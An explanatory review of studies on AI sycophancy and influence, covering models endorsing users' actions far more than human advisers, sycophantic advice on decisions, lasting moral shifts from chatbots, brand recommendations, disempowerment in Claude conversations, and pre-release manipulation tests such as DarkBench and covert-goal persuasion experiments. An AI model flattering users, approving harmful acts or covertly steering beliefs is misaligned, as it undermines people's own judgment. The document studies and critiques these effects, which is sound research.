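Human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of 3,027 requests for personal advice, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had decided against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also approved of 47% of potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Cheng and colleagues summarise these results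 as models affirming users "49% more often than humans". That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, because it matches the average of the three results (48, 51 and 47).

Poor judgment is a simpler possible explanation for the Reddit result than flattery. The forum had judged all the writers to be at fault, so a model that answered at random would have sided with 50% of them. To separate flattery from poor judgment, the test would also need disputes in which the writer was in the right. The advice result doesn't have this problem, but it leaves out every reply that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests, or 29%. The researchers tried various ways of counting the other replies and report that models still endorsed users' actions far more often than humans did.

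They then ran three experiments on how approval affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

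| Experiment | Felt more in the right (points) | Less willing to repair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to be from an AI or a person | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 1.04 | 0.49 |

Each figure is the difference between participants who received approval and those who received disapproval. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where participants already had a history with the other person and a view of their own. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

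A warm tone made no clear difference to these judgments. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The approving replies probably had their effect partly because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants still preferred them. In the live chats, they rated the approving model's answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

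The experiments can't show whether approval hardened anyone's view, because they compared it only with disapproval. The reported percentages imply that people in the live chat rated themselves at roughly 5.2 out of 7 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. Approval caused the whole gap if they would have said 4.2 without any chat, but it had no effect if they would have said 5.2. The retailer's comparison of two opposite promotions had the same problem.

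Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. This matters as much as the main result for anyone testing a model before release. If the student asks how to get her flatmate to apologise and the assistant only offers tips, she may conclude that it agrees he should. A score based only on explicit verdicts would exclude that reply and most other replies to requests for advice.

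It is also unclear how often approval was bad for the person, since some people may have been right not to apologise. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had at least judged the writer to be at fault, but in the live chats nobody knew who had been at fault, and the model took its assigned side regardless.

### Thirty decisions with and without advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that received no advice, which the quarrel experiments lacked. They recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each person ten decisions from a set of 30. They took the set from an earlier economics paper, so they couldn't pick tasks that favoured a particular result. Most of the tasks involved real money. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on what people wanted or valued, such as how much to save or whether to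 support a policy that raises both incomes and prices.

Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. For about a third of their decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For the rest, they first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for up to four minutes. The baseline assistant was told to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic version was also told to help people feel confident in their initial leaning and their reasons for it.

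Conlon and Schwardmann use "polarisation" to mean the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. These invented figures show how the measure works:

| | Without a chat | After a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift from people leaning towards a large gift | $1.90 | $1.80 |
| Average gift from people leaning towards little or nothing | $0.90 | $1.00 |
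| Gap | $1.00 | $0.80 |

The chat changes the gap by 0.80 − 1.00 = −$0.20. To combine results for gifts, tax bills and savings, the researchers divide each change by the standard deviation of choices in that task among people who had no chat. If that standard deviation is $1 here, the effect is −0.20 standard deviations. A negative effect means the advice moved people's choices closer together, and a positive one means it moved them further in the direction they were already leaning.

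The baseline assistant was clearly sycophantic. The researchers had another model record which of 201 listed considerations the assistant raised in each conversation, and they checked a sample of its ratings against those of human assistants. On average, 62% of the considerations raised in a conversation supported the way the user was leaning. In all 30 tasks, the assistant also agreed with users more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them.

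The advice nevertheless pulled choices together by 0.22 standard deviations. People who leaned towards a higher number chose 0.11 lower than they would have without advice, and people who leaned towards a lower number chose 0.10 higher. Without a chat, the gap between the two groups was 1.03, so advice closed about a fifth of it. The estimated effect was a narrower gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task in which advice widened the gap by an amount anywhere near statistical significance was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The effect didn't differ clearly between moral and other decisions, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

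With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the effect on the gap shrank to −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The extra agreement cancelled the benefit of the advice, but it didn't leave people further apart than no advice would have.

### Whether people had learned something

Choices could move together because people learned something or because they got confused. Confusion matters most in either-or decisions, where someone who was going to follow their leaning can only change in one direction. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in the three either-or tasks with ratings of how certain people were, the overall effect fell from about −0.21 to −0.13, so these tasks contributed a good deal to it. But confused people should also be less accurate, and in tasks with a correct answer, errors were 0.12 standard deviations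 smaller after a baseline chat.

The researchers argue against extra time to think as another possible cause, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated for longer and because it depended on what the assistant wrote.

Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that the baseline assistant made people more certain of their choices, including in tasks with no correct answer, and treat this as a sign that the advice was informative. This inference is weaker, because certainty can come from agreement as well as from information. In Wason's puzzle, people became more confident while learning almost nothing. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the more sycophantic assistant raised certainty more than the baseline did but seems to have reduced errors less. For decisions about gifts or savings, nobody knows whether the final choices were better.

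### Predicting the effect from what the model writes

Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked them to predict the result. Most of the researchers (84.7%) correctly expected the assistant to be sycophantic. Asked how a sycophantic assistant would affect people's choices, 82.3% predicted that it would push them further apart. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones, and the answers were similar across fields.

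Of the minority who expected the assistant to bring choices together, nearly three quarters predicted that a more sycophantic assistant would do this more strongly, so they seem to have expected flattery to backfire. Sycophancy instead weakened the effect. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the assistant would bring choices together and that sycophancy would work against this.

In testers' terms, these experts predicted propensity well but got the direction of efficacy wrong. This mistake is easy to make because a transcript shows how often the assistant agrees with the user, but not which of its points are new to the user. A developer who reads sycophantic transcripts and concludes that users will become more extreme makes the same inference. But the survey covered only one experiment, and the same experts might do better on quarrels or politics.

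A more mechanical method did better at one part of the problem. The researchers used 60 standard opening messages, one for each combination of task and leaning, and rated only the assistant's first reply to each. In tasks where more of the first reply supported the user's leaning, advice made people converge less. Each additional 10 percentage points of support went with a change of about +0.07 standard deviations. The slope was steeper for ratings of full conversations, at +0.11, but those ratings require people to have the conversations first, and a user's own messages affect what the assistant brings up.

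For example, suppose an update raises the share of supporting points in first replies from 60% to 70%. A developer whose current assistant has an effect of −0.20 could forecast −0.13 for the new one without recruiting more participants. But the −0.20 has to come from an experiment with people. The developer can't tell from the share alone whether the effect is positive or negative, since even an assistant with 62% of its points on the user's side moderated choices. Conlon and Schwardmann also estimated the slope from the same data they used to measure the effects. Predicting the results for new tasks and models in advance would be a firmer test.

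The content of the replies predicted the effect better than their manner did. The best predictor was the share of supporting considerations, followed by agreement and then flattery. A sycophancy test that counts compliments would therefore measure the weakest of the three predictors.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the 60 messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All gave more supporting than opposing points, but about two thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline assistant, and sycophancy showed no clear upward trend since 2024. They infer that other assistants would also make people's choices more similar, which is plausible, but they didn't test those models on people.

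### Why both results can be right

The two papers seem to disagree about whether agreeable advice is harmful, but they compared different things.

| | Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | An assistant that tells users they were wrong | No chat |
| Subject | A past conflict from the participant's life | An unfamiliar decision, usually about money |
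| What the assistant could add | Little beyond the participant's own account | Calculations, rules and overlooked considerations |
| Outcome | Ratings of one's own conduct and intentions | A choice, usually with money at stake |

The choice of comparison alone could explain the disagreement. In the 30 decisions, the more sycophantic assistant looks harmful compared with the baseline assistant but roughly harmless compared with no advice. Without the no-chat group, Conlon and Schwardmann would have found only that sycophancy drives people apart. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of approval and challenge, because it compares an agreeable assistant with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, also with a challenging one.

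*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the comparison matters. In three experiments with 3,285 people, chatbots that agreed with people's political views made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed did the reverse. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, standard models that weren't told to agree or disagree had no effect on attitudes in that study.

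Rathje and colleagues' results, like those for first replies and Wason's puzzle, support the finding that content matters more than manner. The one-sided choice of facts drove the change in people's attitudes, while validation drove how much they enjoyed the chat. This suggests that a developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided selection of facts would make the assistant less pleasant but not much less influential.

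The subject probably also matters. An assistant can calculate a tax bill correctly whichever way the user leans, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account, and the most useful missing information is what the flatmate was thinking. It could still suggest that he may have had his reasons, but approving replies tended to leave out such points. People also care more about having behaved well than about having guessed a tax bill correctly. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks don't test this, because sharing $3 with a stranger involves no past behaviour to defend. The two researchers do suggest that sycophancy may harden views more on subjects tied to a person's identity or self-image.

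The papers also differ on whether users want sycophancy, perhaps because they compared different levels of it. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred approval, and Rathje and colleagues' preferred chatbots that agreed with them, but both groups were choosing between agreement and opposition. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were choosing between a baseline assistant that was already fairly agreeable and a more sycophantic one, which they found slightly less useful and enjoyable. People may like an assistant to agree with them only up to a point. If so, training on users' ratings would make a blunt model more agreeable, but the increase would eventually stop.

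These explanations reconcile the results, but they don't show how an ordinary assistant affects someone in the student's position. Cheng and colleagues checked that their approving model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, but two models can reach the same verdict while differing in how much they say about the other person. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people with real quarrels, let some talk to an unmodified assistant, give the others no advice, and compare how many in each group apologise.

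## What lasts, and what shows up in ordinary use

Researchers measured most of the shifts described so far within minutes of a conversation. But the student may not buy her laptop until next week, and she will see her flatmate every day until summer, so it matters how long a shift lasts. Follow-up results so far are mixed. People who lost some of their belief in a conspiracy theory after talking to GPT-4 in 2024 still believed it less two months later, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 15% of an opinion shift remained after five to ten months. Studies of a single conversation also can't show whether influence builds up when someone uses the same assistant every day.

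### Moral judgments after two weeks

The claim that a shift can grow over time comes from a very small study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong analysed ratings from 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, 47 of whom answered the follow-up. Each person rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes.

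For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act with hidden instructions to lower the person's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Participants rated each act again right afterwards and about two weeks later.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation, and it was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which happened to only 26 of the people in the analysis, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. The changes between the second and third ratings were too small to distinguish from chance, though the researchers conclude that the effect lasted and even strengthened.

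A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Someone who rates an act 8 on a bad morning may well give it a 7 on an ordinary one. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and over two weeks one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4. Both have moved one point in the direction the chatbot pushed, so it would seem to have worked in both cases. If the same drift happens among the control acts, the two changes cancel out in the average.

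The researchers checked for this by looking separately at control acts that people had first rated above 5. These ratings didn't clearly change during the five-minute chat, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks the control ratings fell, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered didn't clearly change. The researchers treat this as evidence of persistence, but it means the gap between the two sets of acts narrowed. Some of the original shift may have remained, though it is unclear how much.

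Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. Those ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, but two weeks later the overall difference from the control acts had disappeared. With 53 participants, the study is reasonable evidence that a chatbot can shift moral judgments for a few minutes, weak evidence that the shift lasts, and no good evidence that it grows.

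### Whom people turn to

Repeated conversations might also change where people go for advice. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a person or both.

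| Daily conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a person, day 1 | Chose a person, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Across all three groups, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The trial had no group that avoided chatbots, so the best comparison is the group that discussed non-personal topics. The share choosing AI rose by 12.8 points more among people who discussed personal topics than in that group, and by 10.7 points more among people who chose their own topics. Only the personal-topic group had a clear fall in the share choosing a person.

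Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. But people who could talk about anything shifted nearly as far towards AI as those in the personal group. Only 9.6% of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. A little personal conversation among everyday tasks may be enough to make an assistant seem like a reasonable confidant.

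The groups differed before the trial began, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap between groups of this size. Dropout might explain it, since the final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial choice, but that can't correct for every difference between people who stay and people who leave. They also measured what people said they would do rather than whom they talked to, and they took no measurements after day 28.

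The same researchers ran two shorter experiments in which 944 people spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

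Their own counts suggest that most of the gap between the two groups came from strangers making human company more appealing, although the question changed slightly between the two measurements. About 68% of the people who talked to the AI already preferred an AI beforehand, and that share barely changed. Among people who talked to a stranger, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. People also found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected. A developer worried about people withdrawing into chatbots could take some encouragement from this, because it suggests that a short conversation with another person can make people less inclined to choose an AI.

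### Three weeks of agreeable advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans that varied how agreeable the AI was, which neither of the previous experiments did. Participants had 12 conversations with an assistant that affirmed their views, challenged them or stayed neutral, while a fourth group had none. The researchers chose topics on which affirmation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

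Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from people close to them. They generally favoured the people, but on a seven-point scale the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted the whole trial, with little sign that it grew. But participants felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant as the weeks passed, although it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. An assistant that remembers its users might have a larger effect.

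People who used the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they didn't spend less time with others. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so it is weaker evidence than their four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for AI advice clearly differed between the groups. There was no clear difference in how understood participants felt by other people, how willing they were to admit that they might be wrong, or how favourably they rated themselves against the average person.

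The researchers made the neutral assistant by taking GPT-4o's ordinary answers and having a model remove any remaining praise or agreement. Their comparison therefore shows what affirmation adds to an assistant more impartial than those most people use. An ordinary assistant would probably fall somewhere between the neutral and affirming ones.

An additional experiment with 1,099 people is relevant to the student's quarrel with her flatmate. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than people who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, had found large differences between the effects of approval and *disapproval*. Disapproval may make people reconsider, while approval mostly leaves their views unchanged. This is only a possible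 explanation for the results, because the two experiments measured different things.

### Whether people follow the advice

The student might ask an assistant about her flatmate and then ignore its advice. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, tested in a trial whether people act on AI advice. Participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), they reported following its advice. The trial's title summarizes the result: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

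Reports of this kind can overstate an assistant's influence. If it tells the student to go to bed earlier before her exam and she does, she can truthfully say she followed its advice, even if she would have done so anyway. She may also remember the suggestions she acted on better than those she didn't. Advice can also be useful without making someone measurably happier, because a better laptop or a well-worded apology solves only one of the many problems that affect a person's well-being.

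The quality of advice seems to affect whether people follow it. *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues, who varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. When the justifications were poor, few people adopted the advice. But a reader can more easily judge whether a justification sounds good than whether it is true or complete.

### Comparing a week of browsing with earlier weeks

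Browsing records don't depend on people's memory. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) examines whether people look up a brand after an AI assistant recommends it. It uses records from people who had agreed to share both their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Iannelli and Ai are employees of Scrunch AI, a company that analyses how AI assistants affect shopping.

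Nobody assigned these people to groups, so the researchers compared each person with their own past. Suppose an assistant recommends Laptop B to the student on 29 May. They record whether she searches for the brand on Google during the following seven days. They then look at three earlier weeks, beginning on 1, 8 and 15 May, and record the same thing for each. After doing this for every recommendation, they calculate:

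effect = share who searched in the week after − average share who searched in the three earlier weeks

If the student searches for laptops every week, her habit is present in both periods, so the subtraction removes it. The periods also need to be the same length, because anyone is more likely to search for a brand in seven days than in one.

The researchers use the week beginning on 22 May to check whether she is new to the brand. If she searched for it, visited its website or looked at its products in an online shop that week, they don't count her as new, because existing customers look at a brand's website anyway. For example, someone who asks how to save a Netflix download will probably open Netflix that day, and the assistant will probably mention Netflix in its answer, but the mention won't have caused the visit.

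When Iannelli and Ai included every mention of a brand, visits to its website were already 1.68 percentage points above normal in the three days *before* the assistant named it. Some visits after a mention might therefore have happened anyway, so they limited their main analysis to people who had shown no recent interest in the brand. They also used a small language model to separate recommendations ("consider the Garmin Forerunner") from passing mentions ("you can use Samsung Pay").

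| What the person did | Earlier weeks | Week after a recommendation | Effect of a recommendation (points) | Effect of a passing mention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | +4.3 | +1.8 |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | +2.4 | +1.1 |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | +1.0 | +0.3 |

About 43 of every 1,000 recommendations to people who seemed new to the brand were followed by a search for it that was not expected from earlier weeks. Nearly 93% were followed by no search for the brand, but the effect is still considerable for a sentence in a chat, particularly when millions of people receive such sentences. The estimate for retailers' pages is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points.

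### Ruling out other explanations

A person who asks about laptops will probably look at laptops whatever the assistant answers. To account for this, Iannelli and Ai compared recommended brands with rivals that the same answer could have named but didn't. Searches rose by 4.4 points for the recommended brand and 0.6 points for the rivals, while website visits rose by 2.7 and 0.3 points. A general interest in laptops or a busy day online should have increased interest in the rivals as well. The comparison is less convincing for retailers' pages, where the increases were 0.8 and 0.3 points and the intervals overlap.

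The effect on searches was also about the same among people who hadn't looked at any of the listed brands in that category during the previous week. It was somewhat smaller, at 3.4 points, when the assistant recommended a brand the user hadn't named. This suggests most of the effect doesn't come from people asking about a brand they already had in mind.

Even so, Iannelli and Ai concede that they can't rule out an interest in one specific brand that arises in the same session. For example, a student might hear a lecturer praise Laptop B's battery in the morning, then ask an assistant for a light laptop that lasts all day, without naming a brand. The assistant recommends Laptop B, and she searches for it, as she would have done after the lecture anyway. Her earlier browsing wouldn't reveal this interest, and she would have no such interest in the rivals.

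The rivals are an imperfect comparison for a related reason. A good assistant names the laptops that suit the request and leaves out the ones that don't. People might have looked at the more suitable brands anyway, so some of the difference could reflect a good match rather than the recommendation's effect. Researchers could settle this by randomly choosing which of two equally suitable brands an assistant names, as Salvi and colleagues randomly chose which books to sponsor.

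Outsiders would also have trouble checking the results. Iannelli and Ai don't disclose how many people were in the panel or in any of the comparisons, because they consider those numbers commercially sensitive. Their employer sells analyses built on the same data, so it benefits if brands believe that assistants matter. The confidence intervals give some idea of the precision, but readers have to trust the researchers about everything that went into them.

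A company that compares two assistants by what their users do next could also mistake a difference between audiences for a difference between models. Recommendations by ChatGPT appeared to increase searches by 6.6 points and those by Gemini by only 1.5, but there was no clear difference among people who used both. ChatGPT's users seem to be more active online in general. They were even about three times as likely to search for fantasy creatures, which ChatGPT had been mentioning unusually often because of a problem in its training.

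### From a search to a preference

If the student searches for Laptop B, the browsing records show that she paid attention to it but, like sales records, they don't show why. She may have learned of a new option, formed a new belief about the battery or changed her priorities. She may also be looking for bad reviews because she distrusts the recommendation.

A visit to a shop's page is closer to a purchase, but Iannelli and Ai couldn't see whether anyone bought anything. To learn whether people's preferences had changed, researchers would also need to have them rate laptops before and after the conversation and compare those ratings with the browsing records, though the rating task might itself prompt people to search.

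The records also miss some influence, because someone could read a recommendation, remember it, and buy the laptop in a shop a month later. People rarely clicked from the assistant's answer directly to a brand or retailer. They usually searched for the name instead, so a shop that counted only visitors arriving from ChatGPT would miss most of the effect.

### What purchase conversations leave out

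Conversation logs seem a natural place to look for people's reasons, since buyers can say in them what they think of a suggestion. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched 317 real conversations for people seeking advice on what to buy. He found 67 usable cases from April 2023 to July 2025, more than half of them about hotels and other lodging.

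The assistants suggested products, services or places to buy them in 52 of the 67 cases. The user wrote again about the same purchase in only 18 cases. Those 18 people sent 47 more messages, mostly asking for other options, prices or practical details. One person rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away. Nobody reported buying anything, promised to buy anything, or gave up on the purchase.

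The advice may still have had an effect, since people who have booked a hotel have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Tannenbaum points out that the logs are consistent with all 67 people having made a purchase, or none of them. The sample is also small and unrepresentative. His company, Aiso, helps brands improve their visibility in AI answers and had selected the conversations for business research. An AI assistant labelled them, and no second person checked the labels.

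Surveys seem to give a much clearer answer. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026, by the marketing company Semrush, in which 57.51% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. Almost exactly as many said a chatbot had put them off a purchase. But the question was whether this had *ever* happened, and a small chance adds up over many conversations. If each conversation has a probability q of leading to a purchase, and the conversations are independent, then the chance of at least one purchase in m conversations is:

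1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If each shopping conversation has a 10% chance of leading to a purchase, the chance of at least one purchase in eight conversations is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%. The survey result would be possible, then, even if nine out of ten shopping conversations led to no purchase. Nobody knows how many such conversations the respondents had, so the true rate could be higher or lower. People may also be wrong about what made them buy something.

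### Signs of lost judgment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the largest study of ordinary conversations, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and elsewhere looked for "disempowerment", which Anthropic describes as an AI shaping someone's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that it fundamentally compromises the person's own judgment.

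The researchers used an analysis pipeline designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations that risked distorting the user's picture of reality, leading them to value judgments that weren't really their own, or leading them to act against their values. For example, an assistant might confirm the student's suspicion that her flatmate is sabotaging her exams, tell her that protecting herself matters more than talking to him, or write him an angry message that she sends unchanged and later regrets.

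BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. An unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, gives a rate of about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and reports that mild cases were much more common. Rates were substantially higher than average in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Software development, which made up about 40% of all use, carried very little risk.

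Low rates can still affect many people. The researchers estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a user who showed signs of severe vulnerability. These figures count conversations rather than people, so the 76,000 could come from users who each had one such conversation or from a much smaller group who had several. A developer would need to respond differently in each case.

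The rates also describe potential harm, which a reader can judge from the chat. Cases in which the harm seemed to have happened were rarer, perhaps because most people ignored the bad advice or corrected it with a friend's help. It may also be because people seldom return to a chat to report what they did, as with Tannenbaum's hotel guests. The analysis covers one week of one company's product, and the company helped decide what counted as severe.

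Judging whether someone's values have changed is harder still. The student might begin a conversation wanting to keep the peace and end it wanting an apology. The assistant may have replaced her values with its own, or it may have helped her admit something she had felt for months. Researchers can't tell which from the log, because it doesn't record how she ranked peace and fairness beforehand or what she would have concluded alone. Her rating of the chat might not help much either. According to The Decoder, affected users initially rated these conversations positively, so a developer who relied on ratings given at the time could mistake some of the worst conversations for good ones.

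## What developers test before release

Conversation logs and user ratings exist only once people are using an assistant. Before release, a developer can test its influence in three ways. The cheapest is to send the model a fixed list of prompts and score the answers. A more expensive way is to have a second model play the user and score the assistant's side of the conversation. The most expensive is to recruit human participants and measure how much their wants and beliefs change.

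Suppose the retailer has a new version of its laptop assistant. It could ask every version the same 500 questions and count how often each recommends Laptop B. It could also have a simulated student complain about the price and check whether the assistant invents a deadline for the offer. But to learn whether more students would choose Laptop B, the retailer has to recruit students. Fixed prompts and simulated users measure propensity, while experiments with people measure efficacy. The cheaper tests can forecast an assistant's influence only if propensity and efficacy are related.

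### Fixed prompts

DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Other models grade the answers. To test for brand bias, a prompt might ask which company makes the best chatbot, and the grader checks whether the model favours its own maker. To test for "sneaking", a prompt asks the model to rephrase a text, and the grader checks whether the model changed the meaning. The flight-booking test described earlier, in which many models recommended expensive sponsored flights, also scored answers to prewritten requests.

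These tests are easy to repeat, so they work well for checking whether an update has made a particular behaviour more common. They don't show what the model would write in its fifth message to someone who keeps objecting, and they detect only what the graders look for. For example, outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), few of the answers were overtly harmful. But in the book experiment, models steered readers with ordinary remarks, such as a warning that a book starts slowly, which no grader would call overtly harmful.

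A fixed-prompt test can still help with forecasting if it measures the right thing. Conlon and Schwardmann found one such measure, the share of one-sided points in first replies, but they needed human participants to show that it was predictive.

### Simulated conversations

Simulated users let testers see how a model behaves over several messages. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) used them to study models that nobody had told to persuade. The researchers took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated topics, and turned each into a one-sentence question. A simulated user asked the question and continued in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or correcting the model. The researchers tested five models, each with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.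 Another model labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

Without the instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of replies. An assistant that told the student how long Laptop B's battery lasts, and why this matters for long lectures, would count as using persuasion. Because nearly every reply counts, the test can't separate good advice from bad. Poungpeth and colleagues also caution that a reply containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive, and they didn't measure anyone's beliefs.

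The types of techniques used are more informative than the total. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of all replies. Encouragement may be what a distressed person needs, but the researchers point out that it could also validate harmful beliefs. Qwen3 used more affirmation and emotional appeals than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence. The simulated user's style mattered much less than the topic or the model. A tester with a small budget might therefore vary the topics first, but real users may differ from one another more than one model's imitations of them do.

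The instruction to persuade made framing, which means presenting facts in a way that favours one reading, 18.4 percentage points more common. It also reduced the share of replies that prompted the user to reflect from about 21% to 3.7%. The laptop assistant's question about where the student would be working is an example of such a prompt. A sudden drop in these questions might be a better warning of steering than the presence of arguments.

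Poungpeth and colleagues also labelled 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Of these, 63.4% contained a persuasive technique, and 22.6% appealed to logic. But a Reddit comment can be a single line, and a longer reply has more room for techniques, so the gap doesn't show that the models' replies are aimed more at persuading.

The results of such tests also depend on how they are scored. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates about British politics among 13 students and nine versions of three language models. Software scored the debates by formal rules of argument, under which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's claim or withdrawing their own. Members of the public also read excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. Their choices ranked all nine model versions above every student,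 but the models did much worse under the formal rules. Neither ranking shows whether anyone would have changed their mind, and the public readers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance.

### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Akbulut and colleagues measured both propensity and efficacy in Gemini 3 Pro, so they could test whether one predicts the other. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read the one-sided cards. The others talked to one of the two versions of the model with a covert goal, one given a list of manipulative techniques and the other told not to deceive anyone.

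In the finance experiment, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a steady fund and a riskier one, then divided it again after the conversation or the cards. The researchers then gave them a small bonus, $1 in the United States, to keep or to stake on their final division. Participants believed that the stake could double, stay the same or halve, depending on the funds' past performance.

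Only people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards could "flip" their belief. Anyone else could "strengthen" it by moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, but their counts also give these percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model with a goal and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
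| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
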